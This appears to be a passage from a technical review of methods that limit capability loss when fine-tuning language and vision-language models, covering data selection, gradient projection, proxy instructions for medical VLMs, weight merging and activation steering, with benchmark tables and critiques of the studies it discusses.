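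To test each score separately, the researchers used it to sort a set of human preferences into fifths, then trained Llama on each fifth. When they sorted by margin, average accuracy on five general benchmarks fell by 0.08 points with the lowest-risk fifth and by 3.48 with the highest-risk fifth. When they sorted by length, it fell by 0.38 and 2.19 points. Contrary to the paper's theory, similarity didn't predict forgetting, but it did predict how much the model learned about people's preferences.

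In the next table, "loss" is the fall in average accuracy on the five benchmarks. "Gain" is the rise in the share of new pairs for which the model assigns the higher probability to the preferred answer. Both are in points.

| Model and training goal | All pairs: loss / gain | Random 5%: loss / gain | BALIGN's 5%: loss / gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.09 / 3.16 | 0.86 / 4.61 |
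| Llama-3.1-8B, harmlessness | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.93 / 10.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.38 / 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness | 1.49 / 8.06 | 0.70 / 3.46 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

Training on a random 5% of the pairs was enough to avoid more than half of the loss in every row. Every run made three passes through its data, so training on the full set updated the weights about 1,000 times, compared with about 50 for the 5% sets. Much of the benefit probably comes from training less.

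BALIGN's gain matched or beat the full dataset's every time, while random selection's fell short by as much as 57%. The evidence that BALIGN loses less than random selection is weaker. For Llama's helpfulness training, BALIGN lost 1.2 points less, but nine of HumanEval's 164 problems account for 1.1 of those points. Random selection did better on instruction following (80.2% against 78.5% on IFEval).

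The gain is also a weak measure of usability, because Kim and colleagues tested whether the models could rank ready-made answers, and a model that ranks answers well may still write poor ones. A developer who sees losses after DPO could start by training on a small random sample, which takes almost no compute, and then test whether BALIGN does better.

### Projecting updates away from general abilities

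If the gradient for the new training conflicts with the gradient for an old ability, a developer can remove the conflicting part before each update. Sun and colleagues do this for safety training. They compute gradients on small sets of general examples and turn them into perpendicular directions of length one, $u_1, u_2, \dots$ They then subtract from the safety gradient $g$ whatever lies along those directions:

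$$\tilde g = g - \sum_j (g \cdot u_j)\, u_j$$

The two-weight model used earlier to explain gradient conflict had $g_{\text{old}} = (3, 1)$ and $g_{\text{new}} = (-2, 1)$. The direction to protect is $u = (3,1)/\sqrt{10}$, and the part of $g_{\text{new}}$ along it is

$$(g_{\text{new}} \cdot u)\,u = \frac{-5}{10}\,(3, 1) = (-1.5, -0.5).$$

Subtracting it leaves $\tilde g = (-0.5, 1.5)$, whose dot product with $(3,1)$ is zero. With a step size of 0.01, the ordinary update raises the old loss by 0.05 and lowers the new loss by 0.05. The projected update leaves the old loss approximately unchanged and lowers the new loss by 0.025, half as much as the ordinary update.

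The formula removes the overlap even when the two gradients agree, so it also removes any improvement the new training would have made to the old ability.

Sun and colleagues used two sets of 200 examples, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. They recalculated the directions every 5 updates in DPO and every 30 in SFT, because the directions change as the model does. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after SFT and then DPO on safety data. StrongReject tests whether the model resists harmful requests, and SimpleQA tests its accuracy on short factual questions. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

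| Version | StrongReject | IFEval | SimpleQA | GPQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 34.2 | 73.5 |
| Ordinary training | 95.5 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 31.0 | 72.1 |
| Merged with the original | 73.4 | 60.4 | 1.6 | 31.1 | 72.9 |
| LoRA | 100.0 | 29.4 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 64.8 |
| General data mixed in | 73.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 | 28.5 | 70.9 |
| Projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 31.3 | 70.6 |

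Projection kept nearly all of the model's instruction following and all of the safety gain. Merging models or mixing in general data recovered part of the instruction following but lost much of the safety gain. Projection preserved less instruction following on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose IFEval score fell from 67.3 to 43.3 with ordinary training and to 57.7 with projection.

Projection did worse than ordinary training on MMLU, perhaps because neither reference set protects exam knowledge. In a separate DPO experiment, protecting only helpfulness left the SimpleQA score at 1.9, while protecting only truthfulness kept it at 3.2. A hospital that needs a model to do drug calculations would therefore want examples of them in the reference set. Sun and colleagues tested text models, so their work doesn't show how well projection protects a VLM.

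The paper's headline figure, an average gain that rises from 34.0% to 42.7%, is hard to interpret because it averages relative changes. SimpleQA's starting score is so low that a difference of 2.5 correct answers per hundred questions accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points. The 12-point difference on IFEval is much better evidence.

LoRA's poor results are surprising because it nearly eliminated losses on text tasks in Tu and colleagues' VLMs. Limiting how the weights can change evidently doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour.

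Projection also adds less training time than mixing in general data. SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes alone, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 4 hours 5 minutes with 10,000 general examples mixed in.

### Tuning a medical VLM without written instructions

Hospitals have many images with reports but few with questions and answers. A simple way to train on the reports is to put the same request, such as "Describe this medical scan", before each one. But a report doesn't look like a normal reply to that request, so the model may learn to write in report style whatever the user asks.

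In *Instruction-Free Tuning of Large Vision Language Models for Medical Instruction Following*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced the words of the request with eight learned vectors, called a proxy instruction. They started from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct and froze its language model.

1. For one pass through the data, they trained only the eight vectors, until these worked as a request for text in the style of the reports.
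2. For five more passes, they trained the image encoder and its connector, while the vectors changed a thousand times more slowly.
3. They then discarded the vectors. Users type ordinary questions.

The vectors adjust for the mismatch between reports and normal replies, so the encoder doesn't have to. They must change slowly because anything they learn about the images is lost when they are removed. Average accuracy on three datasets was 67.7% when the vectors changed slowly, 64.5% when they trained at full speed and 63.5% when they stayed fixed after the first step.

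The researchers also shuffled the phrases in each description. Otherwise the model can predict a diagnosis from the findings listed before it without looking at the image. The table gives accuracy in percent on multiple-choice questions about skin photographs, white blood cells and mammograms.

| Training | Skin | Blood cells | Breast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 | 34.6 | 43.0 | 39.1 |
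| One written request | 59.4 | 61.7 | 63.9 | 61.6 |
| One written request, phrases shuffled | 74.1 | 62.0 | 67.3 | 67.8 |
| 58 written requests, chosen at random | 3.1 | 27.5 | 27.9 | 19.5 |
| Proxy instruction | 69.8 | 68.4 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Proxy instruction, phrases shuffled | 75.2 | 65.2 | 68.3 | 69.5 |

Shuffling and the proxy instruction each added about six points to the average on its own. When combined with shuffling, the proxy instruction added only 1.7 points, so a hospital could get most of the benefit from shuffling alone.

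Varying the written request failed badly. The model was trained on 58 different requests that all led to the same kind of answer, and it apparently learned to ignore the request. It replied to multiple-choice questions with lists of findings.

On chest X-rays, the original Llama answered 45.4% of questions correctly, the version trained with the proxy instruction 55.4%, and the version trained with both the proxy instruction and shuffling 55.6%. MedGemma-4B answered 40.0% correctly, but it is a much smaller model. The researchers report no version trained with a written request on this dataset, so the 10-point gain may come from training on the X-rays and reports rather than the proxy instruction.

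The evidence that the method preserves instruction following is mostly indirect. A model must follow the question to pick an option, so the accuracy scores partly measure instruction following. Kang and colleagues also show a few replies, but nobody rated a larger sample. When asked for a short explanation of an image, the model trained with a written request listed findings, while the one trained with the proxy instruction wrote sentences. They aimed to preserve instruction following only for instructions related to the training images. Text-only answers should be unaffected because the language model's weights never changed.

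### Mixing the original weights back in

Model merging combines the weights from before and after tuning, with no further training. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses merging as a point of comparison for another method, gives the simplest formula:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

At $\lambda = 0.9$, every weight moves a tenth of the way back to its old value. Yong Lin and colleagues began applying this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2023 and published the work as *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They let $\lambda$ vary by layer because restoring some layers undoes less of the new training than restoring others.

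Ratzlaff and colleagues merged LLaVA-1.6-Mistral with the original Mistral. Their printed formula has the sign the wrong way round. It subtracts the original language model from the VLM's language model and adds a share $\alpha$ of the difference to the VLM, which would move it further from the original. In their results, text scores approach Mistral's as $\alpha$ grows, so the software must have done this instead:

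$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{VLM}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{LLM}} - \theta_{\text{VLM}}) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{VLM}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{LLM}}$$

If a weight is 2 in Mistral and 3 in the VLM, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 gives 2.9, whereas the printed formula gives 3.1. The merge changed only the weights that differed most between the two models.

The table gives some of the results. MME is scored in points and the other tests in percent.

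| Share of original ($\alpha$) | Average of eight text tasks | GSM8K | GQA | MMBench | VizWiz | MME perception | MME cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the VLM) | 56.0 | 32.8 | 55.1 | 40.6 | 51.3 | 1511 | 316 |
| 0.05 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 62.7 | 66.3 | 63.9 | 1490 | 283 |
| 0.1 | 59.3 | 43.1 | 59.8 | 62.9 | 64.4 | 1421 | 273 |
| 0.5 | 58.8 | 40.8 | 14.1 | 46.3 | 13.4 | 1080 | 270 |
| Original Mistral | 58.5 | 39.5 | – | – | – | – | – |

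With a tenth of the original model mixed in, the model recovered most or all of the loss on six of the seven text tasks that had got worse, all except reading comprehension. The merged model averaged higher than Mistral because it also kept the VLM's gain on CommonsenseQA.

Three of the five visual scores rose and both MME scores fell, but the model's visual ability probably didn't improve. The MMBench score rose 26 points after a 5% change, from a starting score far below the 63.0 of the Vicuna version of LLaVA-1.6. The merge may have fixed a problem with the unmerged model's answer format.

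When the original Mistral's share was one half, accuracy on GQA and VizWiz collapsed, because that model never learned to use image vectors. Ratzlaff and colleagues compared the settings on the same tests they used to report results, so a developer should choose the share using separate questions. They didn't test conversation.

A text model tolerates more merging, but its accuracy and usability peak at different settings. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) merged base and instruction-tuned models from three families. The table shows the results for Gemma-3-12B. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. A higher ToxiGen score means less toxic output.

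| Share of tuned model ($\lambda$) | MMLU-Pro (%) | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | IFEval (%) | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.22 | 40.7 | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

At the setting with the best exam accuracy, the model lost almost half of its instruction following. Going back a tenth of the way raised its MMLU-Pro score by 1.6 points and lowered its IFEval score by only 0.9, but its ToxiGen score fell by 28 points. Qwen2.5-7B lost 25 points on ToxiGen at the same setting.

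Hu and colleagues argue that a merged model is no less safe than its base model, which anyone can already download. But a hospital would be using the merged model in place of the tuned one, which is safer.

They also tried values of $\lambda$ above 1, the direction implied by Ratzlaff and colleagues' formula as printed. The IFEval score fell from 75.4% at $\lambda = 1.1$ to 10.3% at $\lambda = 2$.

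### Steering a model while it answers

Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question, without changing its weights. *Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?* (Ray, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) tested a version called MEDASSESS-X on true-or-false medical questions.

They ran the model on questions paired with correct and incorrect answers, recorded the activations in its second-to-last layer, and averaged the differences to get a vector $v$. When the model answers a new question, the software adds a multiple of $v$ to the activation $h$:

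$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

A small classifier chooses between three vectors, one each for questions about triage, medical literature and advice to patients. Each vector came from 200 examples.

Steering raised accuracy from 77% to 82% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 79% to 84% for Gemma-3-27B. The error rate on safety-critical questions fell from 21% to 13% for Llama and from 18% to 11% for Gemma. A random vector barely helped, so the direction matters. The strength also matters, as average accuracy was 78% without steering, 84% at $\alpha = 1$ and 83% at $\alpha = 1.5$.

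The test had only 216 questions, so a 5-point gain is about 11 more correct answers. Some of the reported numbers conflict. The nine models' individual results with steering average 82%, not the reported 84%. According to the text, steering adds 7 to 9% to the time per question, but in the results table every steered model runs faster, perhaps because someone swapped the labels.

The experiment doesn't answer the question in the paper's title either, because the steered models benefited from hundreds of labelled examples that the unsteered ones never saw. To show that steering is a good substitute, Ray and colleagues would need to fine-tune the same Llama and Gemma models on those examples, or put a few of them in the prompt. True-or-false answers also don't measure usability. Steering is attractive in practice because a hospital can switch it off and get the original model back, as long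 as the hospital runs the model itself and can access the model's activations.

### Matching the method to the cause

None of these studies diagnosed the cause of an accuracy loss before choosing a method to address it, so the table's pairings of causes and methods are inferences from how the methods work.

| Diagnosed cause | If the developer can retrain | If the model is finished | What to check afterwards |
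|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten ability | Mix in examples of the old ability, or use projection if a few hundred are available. If the loss came from DPO, try far fewer pairs. | Merge in 5 to 10% of the original weights. | Image tasks, refusals of harmful requests, and abilities missing from the reference examples |
| Bias from narrow data | Broaden the data, or split it and average the resulting models. With only medical reports, shuffle the phrases and try a proxy instruction. | Merge, or run DPO on the model's own answers, which repaired LLaVA-1.5's conversation. | Whether the new skill survives, and whether replies still follow the question |
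| Refusals in the data | Remove refusals of legitimate questions and keep those of harmful ones. | Prompt with examples of direct answers. Merging is a poor choice because it may weaken all refusals. | Both kinds of refusal, counted separately |
| Ability no longer elicited | Add a few examples in the required format. | Put worked examples in the prompt, then try steering if they don't help enough. | Accuracy on new questions, and free-text replies as well as fixed answers |
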